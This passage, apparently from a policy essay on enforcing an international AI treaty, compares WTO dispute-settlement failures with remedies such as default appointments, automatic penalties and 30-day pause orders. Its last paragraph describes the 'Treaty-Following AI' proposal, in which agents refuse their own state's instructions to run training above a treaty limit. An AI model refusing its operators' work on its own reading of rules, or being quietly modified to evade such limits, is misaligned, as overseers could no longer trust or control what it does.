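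If members could stay until they were replaced, the Appellate Body could have kept six of the seven people who were on it in December 2016, twice the number it needs to hear an appeal. But a state that likes the current members could then block their successors indefinitely.

The rule also does not protect a judge who hopes for a second term and fears offending a government. China, the European Union, India and Montenegro proposed single terms of six or eight years to deal with this. According to Van den Bossche, the United States objected that the change would make judges less accountable.

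Default appointment could also work for a standing tribunal, if the treaty said that a named official chooses the new judge when a vacancy lasts three months. The treaty has to include this rule from the start, because the ICJ held in 1950 that the UN Secretary-General could not make up for a missing appointment in a way the treaties had not provided for. Vidigal prefers a related solution for the WTO, in which members agree in advance to send appeals to an "appeal Arbitrator" whenever the Appellate Body cannot sit. The MPIA does this for the members that have joined it. An AI treaty could include the substitute in its main text, so that B would accept it by joining.

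Automatic adoption of WTO rulings was less secure than it looked. Van den Bossche reports that the United States and others believed a ruling issued after the 90-day deadline needed positive consensus, which would have restored the losing state's veto over any late ruling. An AI treaty should state that late rulings are equally binding.

Barring the accused state from voting works better in a large body such as the aviation council than in a council of two. If B were accused in a council of two, its main rival would be the only judge.

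Loss of benefits is the only remedy in the table that gives B a reason to comply. At the WTO, the United States won a panel ruling against China in August 2023 while it was blocking appointments to the Appellate Body. Members could have prevented this with a rule that no state may bring complaints while it blocks appointments. The penalty against B would need to apply automatically, because B could block a vote on whether it was obstructing. It would also need to withhold something B cannot easily supply for itself, so cutting off chips would not work against a country that makes them. A severe penalty may also keep B from joining the treaty. Cihon and colleagues expect that a central AI body will have to choose between strong rules and wide membership.

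Even with these remedies, a case would take too long to stop a 23-day run. The treaty could let its inspectors order a pause of, say, 30 days, which would stand unless the council voted to lift it. B would then need a majority to end the pause, instead of A needing one to begin it. A mistaken order would leave about $300 million worth of chips idle for a month. B could also still ignore an order, even if it was justified.

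*Treaty-Following AI* proposes dealing with compliance before there is a dispute, by having states build AI agents that follow instructions except where these would break a particular treaty. If B's engineers depended on such agents to write and run their training code, the agents would refuse to work on a run above the limit, and A would not need a ruling. The article calls this a self-executing commitment. It would work only if B also used the agents in its secret projects and left them unmodified. The article concedes that a violation inside a state's own networks, such as the use of agents to automate AI research, could go on for much longer before the state faced political consequences. A would therefore still need some way to inspect B's data centres and the software running in them.
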